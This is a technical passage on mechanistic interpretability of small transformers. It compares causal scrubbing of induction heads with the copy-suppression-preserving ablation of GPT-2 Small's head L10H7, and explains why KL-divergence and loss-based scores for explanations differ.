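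### Testing the textbook account

Redwood's researchers turned the two-head account in Olsson and colleagues' paper into three claims, one for each input to the induction heads. In the Dursley example, the query at the second "urs" should come only from the embedding of "urs". The key at the first "ley" should come only from the previous-token head, which has copied "urs" there. The value at the first "ley" should come only from the embedding of "ley".

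They first tested the claims one at a time, leaving the other two inputs intact. For values, they kept the real text's embeddings and took the first layer's contribution from the other text. This restored 90 per cent of the 0.053. The same test for queries restored only 51 per cent, so about half of the heads' effect depends on something in the query besides the current token's embedding.

The test for keys was more demanding because the researchers also wanted to check that head 0.0 acts as a previous-token head. They took its attention pattern from the other text, kept the real text only in what the head reads from the previous position, and replaced what it reads from every other position. This restored 79 per cent.

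With all three claims imposed at once, the score was 35 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, compared with the 0.160 that the textbook account predicts. The researchers were not very surprised. They had described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction-heads paper, whose guesses at the result were roughly right.

The separate tests fall short by 10, 49 and 21 percentage points, which add up to 80, but the joint test falls short by 65. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 = 0.36, close to the joint score of 0.35. The same rule gives the joint score of each of the five later refinements to within 1.5 points. This would happen if each fault removed a share of the effect that the other faults had left. For example, once a bad query has moved a head's attention to the wrong place, a bad value at the right place can do little further harm.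 Six rounded results cannot establish that this is the reason, but they do show that the separate shortfalls can't be used directly to divide the missing 65 points among queries, keys and values.

### Why an earlier test gave higher figures

Redwood had already obtained better scores for similar heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood described tests on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss from ablating that head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percentage points.

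These tests are less demanding. An idealised attention pattern tests whether a researcher can describe where a head attends, but not what computation directs its attention there. The causal scrubbing experiment tests which paths supply that computation, since a head can attend to exactly the expected token for reasons the textbook account omits. The percentages also have different reference points. The 99 per cent is a share of the loss from ablating the previous-token head, while the 79 per cent is a share of the loss from resampling the two induction heads.

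Resampling also adds an error that an idealised pattern does not. Head 0.0 occasionally attends to something other than the previous token. When its attention pattern comes from another text, those exceptions fall at arbitrary positions in the original text and can break a match that would have worked. Exact previous-token attention has no such exceptions, so it can score well even though it describes the head imperfectly.

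### Five refinements

The researchers then looked for the information they had scrubbed away. The table gives the percentage of loss recovered when the queries, keys and values are restricted one at a time, and when all three are restricted together. The last column gives the loss that the joint percentage implies.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
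| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 | 0.194 |
| 1. All first-layer heads, through their average attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 | 0.180 |
| 2. Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 | 0.173 |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 | 0.165 |
| 4. Three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 | 0.167 |
| 5. Separate treatment of atypical tokens | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 | 0.166 |

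First-layer heads often attend substantially to the current token, so the residual stream that the second layer reads at "urs" contains the embedding of "urs" plus a fairly predictable transformation of it. Training will have fitted the induction heads to this combination. The first refinement let queries and values use what all the first-layer heads read from the current token, and let keys use what they all read from the previous token. The attention patterns still came from the other text, so the induction heads could use a first-layer head's average attention to a position, but not how that attention varies with the text.

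This raised the joint score from 35 to 62 per cent. Queries and values still depend on the current token and keys on the one before it, as in the textbook account. The gain came from letting the same information arrive by more routes. The textbook account therefore scores 35 per cent as a claim about the wiring, but 62 per cent is arguably the fairer score if it is read as a claim about what the heads match and copy.

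An induction head might respond more strongly when more than one token matches. In the Dursley example, "D" and "urs" both match, which is better evidence than "urs" alone that "ley" comes next. The heads might also copy only certain kinds of token. To allow for both possibilities, the researchers let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. Of the sets of positions they tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. The joint score rose to 76.

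**Heads left intact.** In the first layer, heads 0.2 and 0.5 often attend almost entirely to the current token and earlier copies of it, and 0.1 does so to some extent. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, 0.2 attended to every "Democratic" so far. In this model the values of first-layer heads contain no information about position, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current token. But the pattern changes completely from text to text. With a pattern taken from another text, the head reads from the positions where that text had repeats, which hold unrelated words in the real text. Averaged over texts, the attention on matching tokens might be only 0.3, even if the head never attends to anything else.

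The third refinement avoided the problem by running these three heads and the previous-token head on the real text. The joint score rose to 91, the highest in the study.

The researchers were happy with recovering 91 per cent, but not with leaving four heads intact to do it. This treated the heads' outputs as important without specifying what the heads compute, so it permitted fewer swaps than a more specific explanation would. They wanted an explanation that made more mechanistic claims and still recovered a similar amount.

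For the queries, they therefore split the output of each of the three self-attending heads into two terms: what the head would output if it attended only to the current token, and the remainder of its actual output. They took the first term from the real text and the second from the other text. If these heads only transform the current token, this swap should not lower the score. The score for queries fell slightly, from 98 to 97.

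The joint score fell further, from 91% to 86%, mainly because the score for keys dropped from 97% to 91%. The researchers had gone back to treating keys as in the second refinement, which meant scrubbing the previous-token head's attention pattern again. They still preferred the explanation that scored 86%, because it made a testable claim about three heads and increased the loss by less than 0.003. A higher percentage is better evidence only when the explanations being compared permit equally severe swaps, since a vague explanation can score well by permitting few.

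**Atypical tokens.** The last refinement accounted for the previous-token head's exceptions. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head at "ve" skips them and attends to "I". The researchers called a position atypical if the previous token was part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe, or was "a" or "an", or if the current token was a full stop or "to". They drew the attention pattern at each position from a text where that position was of the same type. This was the only time in the induction study that they swapped activations because they considered two inputs equivalent.

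The score for keys rose from 91 to 94 and the joint score from 86 to 89. The researchers said the rule was clearly somewhat wrong. It treats two cases as interchangeable, although the head attends two tokens back after "a" and to the previous token at "to". *Causal scrubbing* gives 86 per cent as the study's result, while Chan and colleagues give 89 because they include this last step.

The order of the steps affects how much each appears to add. Because the joint score behaves roughly like a product, improving the queries raises it more once the keys and values are good. The researchers also used the score to guide their refinements, so the final 89 per cent is not an independent check on them. The explanation specifies that the last three tokens matter to the match but not how the heads combine them, and the percentage does not reflect this gap.

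In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the results showed induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. This is a fair criticism of the claim that only the textbook paths matter. But the refinements all keep the textbook core of matching and copying. They add more routes into the match, more tokens to compare, and allowances for heads that deviate from their usual pattern.

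### Later tests of the textbook account

Redwood's results concern two heads in one very small model. Shlegeris wrote that few researchers had followed up on the method, suggesting this was partly because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another participant in the discussion replied that people had used it with decent success on toy models, such as networks trained on modular arithmetic. The studies below use other methods to test parts of the textbook account of induction in other models, several of them much larger, but none reports a causal scrubbing score for that account.

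The previous-token step is well supported. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and nine in OLMo 1B, an open model of similar size. In both models, accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell to zero, while ablating matched random heads did not reduce it. Accuracy before ablation was only 4.05 and 1.00 per cent, so it had little room to fall. The result shows that induction depends on these heads, but not whether other components also contribute to the match.

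Several previous-token heads can serve several induction heads, rather than one serving one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only models to label images from examples given in the same sequence. They found three previous-token heads, each able on its own to support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and all eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. The model got 98 per cent of answers right when only the strongest induction head was active, and about 98 per cent when only that head was removed. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, and Singh and colleagues warn that removing heads one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function. Redwood's first refinement is consistent with there being several previous-token heads,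 since the explanation scored better when keys could use every first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

In larger models, the heads that look most like induction heads account for only part of the model's ability to do induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they attend to the expected token on repeated random text. Replacing the top five heads in each model with their averages removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the benefit the model gets from repetition. The rest may come from other heads that were already doing induction or from heads that take over when the top five are replaced. In either case, an explanation of the top five alone would leave out much of how the model does induction.

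Extra components appear even when the task is pure induction. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a five-layer model that must chain two look-ups to find its answer. A search that removed parts one by one kept seven units. Four of them are the units a standard construction needs: a previous-token head, two matching heads and a unit that reads out the result. The other three are not part of any standard account of induction, but they raised accuracy. The units are directions inside heads, so methods that treat each head as a whole would not have found this structure.

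Other studies have found differences in what heads match and copy. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes induction heads that specialise in long matching prefixes from those that specialise in short ones, which supports Redwood's decision to include more than one token in the match. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window" and the word-copying heads attend to "ane". The word-copying heads therefore differ from the textbook description, in which attention goes to the token just after the match.

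*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a large model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, finds the match. It breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, which are learned directions in the residual stream that respond to recognisable things. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicted "Sally". Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, much as a previous-token head would. But those heads seemed to attend from a first name to a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the paper did not examine what part position plays. The later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

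To check this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" in the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. In a second passage, about Aunt Mary Sue, they found two contributions to the attention on "Sue". One matched the token "Mary" with the position after an earlier "Mary", as in the textbook account, and the other matched the two names as names of an aunt. They called even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

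The copying step looks simpler than the matching step. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that early induction heads in the same model often copy literally, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely, for example pairing a word with its translation or its opposite. In a poem, one of these middle-layer heads attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound, and its OV circuit then copied the line break just as a literal induction head would. In Redwood's small model, the textbook account also explained the values best, at 90 per cent, and the queries worst, at 51 per cent. Luger and colleagues worked from feature attributions on individual examples and did not calculate what share of the head's effect a match on sound would recover.

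## Keeping only the copy-suppression mechanism

Redwood's researchers tested their explanation by restricting what the induction heads could read. McDougall and colleagues instead mostly restricted L10H7's output. They left the head's queries and keys unchanged, but limited which source tokens could contribute to its output and what each could add.

In their explanation, earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, and L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers that token's logit. The researchers' central claim is that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9 per cent of the head's role on text like GPT-2 Small's training data. They say they do not explain precisely when or how strongly the head suppresses a token.

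Other researchers had already found such heads on narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name in the name-completion task. Olsson and colleagues found heads that, like induction heads, detect a repeated pattern, but then lower the logit of the token that followed it. On both tasks the copied token is the right answer, so these heads seem to work against the model. On ordinary text, however, copied predictions are often wrong, and suppressing them can reduce the loss. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied L10H7 on OpenWebText and treated both earlier findings as cases of the same behaviour.

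They began with the positions where the head helps most. They mean-ablated its effect on the output and sampled from the 5 per cent of positions where this raised the loss most, which account for half of the head's benefit. They counted a position as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- The model's ten most likely predictions at the input to L10H7 included a token that had already appeared in the text.
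- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled positions, 80 per cent met all three criteria. In one of these, the passage mentions a tourist area in Beijing and later reads "A university in". The model is about to repeat "Beijing", but L10H7 suppresses it, and the next word is "Northeastern". This sample covers only positions where the head is very useful, so the researchers needed other evidence for the rest of its behaviour.

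### Evidence from the weights

A head's matrices are fixed after training, so researchers can calculate how it would respond to any token without running the model on text. McDougall and colleagues considered an idealised case in which L10H7 gives all its attention to one source token, and that position holds information about nothing else. The head's effect on the logits is then a column of the matrix

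M_OV = W_U W_OV E

Here W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and E contains the effective embedding of every token in the vocabulary. A token's effective embedding is the output of the model's first MLP block when it receives only that token. The researchers used it because later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on it, rather than on the original embedding, to identify tokens. When they deleted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP block, the model's loss fell by 0.003.

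M_OV has a row and a column for each token. Column i lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to token i, apart from a scaling factor, so the diagonal entry is the effect on token i's own logit. If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the lowest in their columns. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry was one of the ten lowest, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the entries were in random order. For 98.86 per cent of tokens, it was in the lowest 5 per cent, a much looser criterion that includes about 2,500 entries.

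Many of the exceptions are function words. The tokens that the head suppresses least include "of", "that", "the", "in" and "to". Copying such words would do little to improve a model's predictions, because an earlier "of" is hardly evidence that "of" comes next. But they are some of the most common words in English, and the calculation counts every vocabulary item once, so 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary could correspond to a smaller share of running text.

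The researchers made a similar calculation for attention:

M_QK = W_U W_QK E

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Row i contains the attention scores that every possible source token receives when the query comes from token i's unembedding vector, which stands in for a prediction of token i. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the diagonal score was the highest in the row, so the query for a predicted token matched that token's own key better than any other.

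A head that looks for earlier copies of the current token, rather than the predicted one, might produce a similar result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. To check, the researchers calculated the queries from effective embeddings, which represent the current token, and the match was much worse. With the head's bias terms included, the median rank of a token's own key fell from first to about 78th. L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of second for queries representing the current token and worse than 1,900th for those representing a prediction.

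Both matrices describe inputs much simpler than real ones. The residual stream entering layer 10 contains far more than a single prediction, and McDougall and colleagues found that the idealised query does not fully represent how the head directs its attention. The 95.72 per cent figure is good evidence that a prediction of "love" can draw the head's attention to "love", but it does not measure how much of the head's attention on real text comes from predictions.

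### Evidence from real text and other models

To test whether the OV calculation holds in practice, the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and collected every pair of positions where L10H7's attention from destination to source was above 10 per cent. In 78.24 per cent of these pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head's direct effect suppressed most, though often not the most suppressed. This is close to the 84.70 per cent calculated from the weights. The check takes the attention pattern as given, so it supports the claim that L10H7 suppresses the tokens it attends to but does not test whether it attends to them because the model is predicting them.

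Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, tested suppression by making it stronger. Their prompts first state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then begin the same sentence again. They multiplied by five the attention that L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, give to the false answer. GPT-2 then gave the true answer to 5,032 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412.

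These heads suppress a repeated answer whether or not it is true, which fits copy suppression better than recalling facts or detecting false statements. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the first sentence instead, strengthening the heads made the model give it less often. The share of true answers fell below 90 per cent with five times the attention and below 70 per cent with ten times.

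The heads do not seem to supply the true answer either. With false statements and the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71 per cent of the time when that answer appeared within the subject of the sentence, where the model could copy it, and 23 per cent of the time otherwise. These experiments changed two heads together and greatly strengthened their attention, so they support the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate how much of L10H7's normal behaviour it accounts for.

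Other heads besides L10H7 also suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK calculation on every head of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppress the correct name in the name-completion task. Across several families of models, heads that suppress the correct name also tend to suppress the continuation of a repeated random sequence. This would be expected if both behaviours came from one general rule, since the random sequences contain no names or grammar. McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppression heads with much weaker effects in the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them.

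It is less clear why a model would devote a head to suppression. McDougall and colleagues offer several theories, one of which is that the head corrects earlier layers that copy too readily. If so, copying should develop before suppression or along with it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that copying came first in Pythia models on the name-completion task. During an early stage of training, the models preferred the wrong, repeated name.

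### How the ablation works

None of this evidence gives a fraction of the head's effect. To measure one, McDougall and colleagues designed copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which deletes everything L10H7 does except the proposed mechanism. CSPA changes the result vectors rⱼ in the head's weighted sum, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ rⱼ, and leaves the attention probabilities Aᵢⱼ as they are. At each destination, the procedure is as follows:

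1. Run the model normally, and record L10H7's attention probabilities and result vectors.
2. Apply the logit lens to the residual stream before L10H7, to estimate how likely the model currently considers each source token as the next token.
3. Keep the result vectors of the 5 per cent of source tokens with the highest estimates, and replace the others with averages. This is the QK part of the ablation.
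4. Project each remaining result vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token. If the projection would raise that token's logit, discard it. This is the OV part.
5. Multiply the projected vectors by their original attention probabilities, add them to the averages from step 3, and use the total in place of the head's direct contribution to the logits.

If uⱼ is the unembedding vector of source token j, step 4 replaces rⱼ with

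pⱼ = min(0, rⱼ·uⱼ / ‖uⱼ‖²) uⱼ

When the head suppresses its source token, pⱼ·uⱼ equals rⱼ·uⱼ, so that token's logit falls by as much as before (ignoring the final normalisation step). For any other token k, the effect on the logit becomes (rⱼ·uⱼ)(uⱼ·uₖ) / ‖uⱼ‖². This is zero if uⱼ and uₖ are perpendicular, but token k is still somewhat suppressed if they point in similar directions. The projection reduces a result vector of 768 numbers to a single number, which measures how strongly the head suppresses the token it attends to.

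In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", the destination is "and", where the model has to predict the next word. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a companion post to the paper, that GPT-2 Small without L10H7 completes the sentence with a second "love". In the intact model, the logit lens shows "love" as a strong prediction before L10H7 acts, and "love" is also a source token, so step 3 keeps its result vector. It replaces the vectors from "All", "fair", "in" and the other tokens with averages. Step 4 then keeps only the part of the "love" vector that points opposite to the unembedding vector for "love".

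Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head attends to "love" with probability 0.5, and the dot product of the result vector for "love" with the unembedding vector for "love" is −6. The head then lowers the logit of "love" by 3, with or without CSPA. Suppose the same result vector also directly raises the logit of "war" by 0.4. If the unembedding vectors for "love" and "war" are perpendicular, CSPA deletes that increase. The probability of "war" still rises, because the probability of "love" falls.

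In a sentence this short, 5 per cent of the source tokens is less than one token, so the example only illustrates the rule. At the thousandth position of a web page, the same rule keeps about fifty source tokens. The rule ranks source tokens against one another and sets no minimum probability, so some of the fifty may be quite unlikely predictions.

The attention probability of 0.5 comes from the normal run, in which the query and key contain everything they usually do. Suppose L10H7 attended to "love" because it was the latest noun, rather than because the model predicted it. "Love" would still be a strong prediction, so step 3 would keep it with the same attention, and CSPA would give the same output. The QK part therefore tests whether the sources that matter are strongly predicted tokens, but not whether the prediction causes the head to attend to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge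 that this filter is "weaker than a weights-based projection", and a stricter version that restricted the query recovered less of the effect.

The strength of the suppression also comes from the real head. A complete explanation would show why the attention to "love" is 0.5 in this sentence and perhaps 0.05 in another. CSPA copies these attention values from the normal run, so an explanation that doesn't account for them scores just as well.

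In the companion post, McDougall and colleagues describe testing each version of the ablation on OpenWebText, looking for cases that clearly resembled copy suppression but weren't preserved, and changing the procedure to include them. They stopped when the ablation seemed to capture everything that looked like copy suppression. The rule has few settings, so they probably didn't overfit it to particular passages. The greater risk is that their definition of copy suppression widened as they changed the ablation, and the final score can't be used to check for this.

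### The results

The score compares CSPA with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions under CSPA, averaged over OpenWebText. D_MA is the same average with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by its mean.

McDougall and colleagues obtained a score of 76.9 per cent, so CSPA moves the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as far as mean ablation does. When they applied each part of the ablation separately, the QK part scored 95.2 per cent and the OV part 81.1 per cent.

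The QK filter alone loses 4.8 points and the OV projection alone loses 18.9. These add up to 23.7, close to the joint shortfall of 23.1, so we can divide the missing effect between the two parts fairly precisely, which was impossible for the textbook account of induction heads. Adding the filter after the projection loses another 4.2 points, and adding the projection after the filter loses another 18.3. In either order, the OV projection accounts for about four fifths of the shortfall.

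L10H7 affects the output almost entirely through source tokens that the model is already inclined to predict, since the predictions hardly change when the filter replaces the contributions of the other 95 per cent with averages. This strongly supports the claim about which tokens matter, though the score is also helped by the filter being lenient about why the head attends to them.

The OV projection is much stricter. It keeps only each source token's suppression of itself, discarding any extra suppression of related words and any direct support for the right answer, along with everything else the token contributes. The 18.9-point drop is small for a restriction that keeps one dimension out of 768, but it also means that the head's output includes effects the simple description leaves out.

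CSPA explains more of L10H7's effect where the head matters most. The researchers sorted the positions by how much mean ablation changes the model's predictions, and divided them into a hundred groups of equal size. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1 per cent of the effect. The overall score of 76.9 per cent weights each group by its share of the total change, so the other 99 groups must together score below 76.9. If the top group accounted for a fifth of the total change, for example, the rest would score about 74 per cent.

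McDougall and colleagues describe 76.9 per cent as a minimum. This is reasonable for the OV part, since a less severe projection that kept the suppression of related words would probably score higher, but harder to justify for the QK part, where a stricter test lowers the score. The full three-step account includes the claim that the model's prediction directs the head's attention, so the figure isn't a lower bound on how much of the head's behaviour that account explains.

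### How the test differs from causal scrubbing

Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives a final score of 89 per cent, 12 points above the score for L10H7. The two tests share the general formula and take their text from OpenWebText, and both use the model with the heads ablated as the reference point. They also both measure only direct effects. McDougall and colleagues chose to do so, while Redwood's induction heads are in the last layer of their model and have no later layers to influence. The other choices differ:

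| | Induction heads, causal scrubbing | L10H7, CSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two attention layers, no MLP blocks | GPT-2 Small |
| Heads explained | Two together | One |
| Replacement value | Activations from one other text | Averages |
| Text scored | Positions where the current token is one that favours induction | All positions |
| Damage measure | Rise in loss | KL divergence |
| Queries and keys | Restricted to the proposed sources of information | Intact |
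| What a source token contributes | Restricted by where the information comes from | Averaged for 95 per cent of source tokens, one direction for the rest |
| Score | 89 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

If an induction head's output is replaced with its output on another text, the head may copy a word from that text, which does more harm than replacing the output with an average. This difference could raise or lower the score, and correcting for it would require rerunning one of the experiments with the other replacement.

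Redwood's score covers only text that favours induction, while McDougall and colleagues made no such selection for their main score. Choosing text where L10H7 matters most raises its score from 76.9 to 88.1 per cent, close to Redwood's 89. The two selections differ, since Redwood's depends on the current token and the other on the head's measured effect, but the comparison shows that choosing favourable text can account for a gap of this size.

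The choice of damage measure can change one head's score by more than the difference between the two studies. Scoring L10H7 by loss instead of KL divergence gives either 82 or 45 per cent, depending on whether increases and decreases in loss are allowed to cancel out.

CSPA leaves the queries and keys of L10H7 intact, so it doesn't test how well the copy-suppression explanation holds up when the queries are restricted. The textbook account of induction did worst when Redwood's researchers restricted the queries.

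Redwood's test was less strict than McDougall and colleagues' on the output side. Redwood's researchers restricted where the values came from, but let the induction heads write whatever they normally compute from those values. They did not require a head that attends to "ley" to write only along the unembedding vector for "ley". McDougall and colleagues imposed that kind of restriction on L10H7, and it caused most of the shortfall in the head's score.

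The scores of 77 and 89 per cent therefore can't be compared directly, and the higher one is not evidence that researchers understand induction heads better than L10H7. A fair comparison would need the same text, replacement value and damage measure for both, and restrictions on the same parts of each head. That would mean restricting L10H7's query to what the model predicts and the induction heads' output to the token they copy.

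## Why KL divergence and loss give different fractions

McDougall and colleagues calculated three scores for L10H7 from the same ablation, CSPA, which keeps only the copy-suppression mechanism. The mechanism explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect when measured by KL divergence, 82 per cent by the average change in loss, and 45 per cent by the average absolute change in loss. Only the first figure is in the main text. The other two are in an appendix that was already in the 2023 preprint.

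All three scores use the same formula, text and reference point, and differ only in how they measure damage at a single position. In the table, P and L are the intact model's predictions and loss at that position, and Q and L′ are the same quantities after an ablation.

| Damage at one position | Score for L10H7 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, D(P‖Q) | 76.9 per cent | How much of the head's influence on the full set of predictions the mechanism reproduces |
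| Change in loss, L′ − L | 82 per cent | How much of the head's net benefit to the model the mechanism provides |
| Size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45 per cent | How closely the mechanism reproduces the head's effect on the correct token, position by position |

### How changes in loss cancel

Take two positions in a text, with invented numbers. Removing the head changes the loss by +0.5 at the first and by −0.3 at the second, so the head helps the model at the first position and hurts it at the second. Keeping only the explanation leaves changes of +0.2 and −0.16. The two loss scores are

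net: 1 − (0.2 − 0.16) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 80 per cent

absolute: 1 − (0.2 + 0.16) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 55 per cent

The explanation accounts for 60 per cent of the change at the first position and 47 per cent at the second. The absolute score lies between the two. The net score is higher than both because the explanation's errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel. If the second error were −0.20, the net score would be 100 per cent, even though the explanation would miss two fifths of the change at the first position and two thirds at the second.

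A more accurate explanation can get a lower net score. Suppose a rival explanation leaves +0.2 and −0.10. It does equally well at the first position and better at the second, so its absolute score is higher, at 63 per cent instead of 55. But its net score falls to 50 per cent, because the head raises the loss at the second position and the rival explanation reproduces more of that increase. The net score is therefore useful for explaining why a head lowers the model's loss, but it is a poor measure of how closely an explanation matches what the head does.

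Cutting L10H7's direct path raises loss by an average of 0.0102, but this average comes from many larger changes in both directions that mostly cancel. McDougall and colleagues were surprised to find that the head hurts the model's predictions at almost as many positions as it helps. They saw a similar pattern in almost all the heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, most of which have a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, do harm at most positions, although their average effect is beneficial.

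An example shows how one ablation can score both 82 and 45 per cent. Suppose that removing the head causes rises in loss that total 11 units and falls that total 9, for a net rise of 2. To match the two reported scores, CSPA must leave rises of 5.68 and falls of 5.32. It would then account for 48 per cent of the rises, 41 per cent of the falls, and 82 per cent of the net rise. The ratio of 11 to 9 is invented, but with any ratio this close to even, the mechanism reproduces roughly half of the head's effect in each direction.

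The mechanism accounts for a larger fraction of the head's effect on the loss where that effect is large. McDougall and colleagues again divided the positions into a hundred groups, this time by the size of the change in loss. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA accounted for 73.3 per cent of the absolute change. It must account for less than 45 per cent across the other 99 groups together. The researchers attribute the low overall figure to the many positions where L10H7 is not very useful to the model.

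### How KL divergence relates to loss

KL divergence is never negative, so a large shift in the predictions at one position cannot cancel a shift at another. It is still closely related to the change in loss. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, one can write

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (change in loss if token i is correct)

KL divergence is the average change in loss when the next token is sampled from the intact model's predictions. If those predictions matched the real frequencies of next tokens, the average change in loss on real text would equal the average KL divergence over a long enough text, and the two scores would agree. GPT-2 Small's predictions are often wrong in systematic ways, so the scores can differ, and for this head they are 5 points apart.

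The two measures also disagree about L10H7's indirect effects. When McDougall and colleagues cut all the paths from L10H7 through later components, the model's loss on real text rose by 0.0016. When they cut all of them except the path to L11H10, the loss rose by only 0.0008. The KL divergence from the original predictions was about 0.003 in both cases. L11H10 also suppresses copying, and without that path it no longer receives the signal that L10H7 has already suppressed a token, so it suppresses the token again.

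The gap between 76.9 and 45 is much larger than 5 points, and much of it may come from how the measures scale. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Removing a head raises the logit of one token by 1, and keeping only the explanation raises it by 0.5, so the explanation accounts for half of the change in logits. The KL divergence is 0.120 without the head and 0.031 with the explanation, which gives a score of 74 per cent. Depending on which token is correct, the loss rises by 0.62 or falls by 0.38 without the head, and rises by 0.28 or falls by 0.22 with the explanation. If each token is correct half the time, the absolute score is 50 per cent. The net score is 74 per cent, the same as the KL score, because the model's probabilities are exactly right here.

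For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits, whereas the loss changes in direct proportion. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the approximation

D(P‖Q) ≈ ½ Var_p(a)

where a lists the change in every token's logit and the variance weights each token by its probability. Halving every change in logits therefore cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter.

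CSPA leaves 23.1 per cent of the KL divergence unexplained. If the unexplained fraction of the change in logits were the same at every position, it would be the square root of 0.231, or about 48 per cent, and the absolute loss score would be about 52 per cent. This would account for about 25 of the 32 percentage points between the two scores. The estimate is rough because the real fraction varies by position, but it suggests that "76.9 per cent of the effect" corresponds to only about half of the head's influence on the logits.

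The squaring also gives more weight to positions where the head has a large effect. CSPA works best at those positions, whether measured by KL divergence or loss, so this weighting raises its score.

### Rare tokens

KL divergence weights each next token by the probability the intact model gives it, so changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count. If a vocabulary has two tokens and an ablation cuts the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.0005, the KL divergence is about 0.0002. If that token is correct, the loss rises by 0.69. Halving a probability of 0.5 would raise the loss by the same amount, but the KL divergence would be 0.144, more than 700 times as large.

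When only one token's logit changes, the approximation used by Turner and colleagues becomes ½ p(1 − p)a², where p is that token's probability and a is the change in its logit. For the same change in logit, this value is about 250 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.001.

CSPA tends to discard effects on rare tokens, because it keeps little except the head's suppression of tokens the model already strongly predicts. If L10H7 slightly raises or lowers the logit of an improbable word that happens to come next, CSPA usually omits that change. The omission barely affects the KL score but can noticeably lower the absolute loss score.

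McDougall and colleagues argue that this happens to some extent, since L10H7's results look worse by loss than by KL divergence. That is true of the absolute score, but the net score is higher by loss. They also found more positions where CSPA noticeably changes the loss but barely changes the KL divergence than the reverse. The difference in scaling would produce the same pattern even without rare tokens, because squaring makes small changes even smaller. Grouping positions by the probability of the correct token would separate the two causes, but they do not report doing this.

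Turner and colleagues found a clear case of a harmful effect on a rare token in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs. They call an estimate of the KL divergence from removing a connection its effectiveness, and the average rise in loss from removing it its helpfulness. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the predictions worse, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN", because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" very low.

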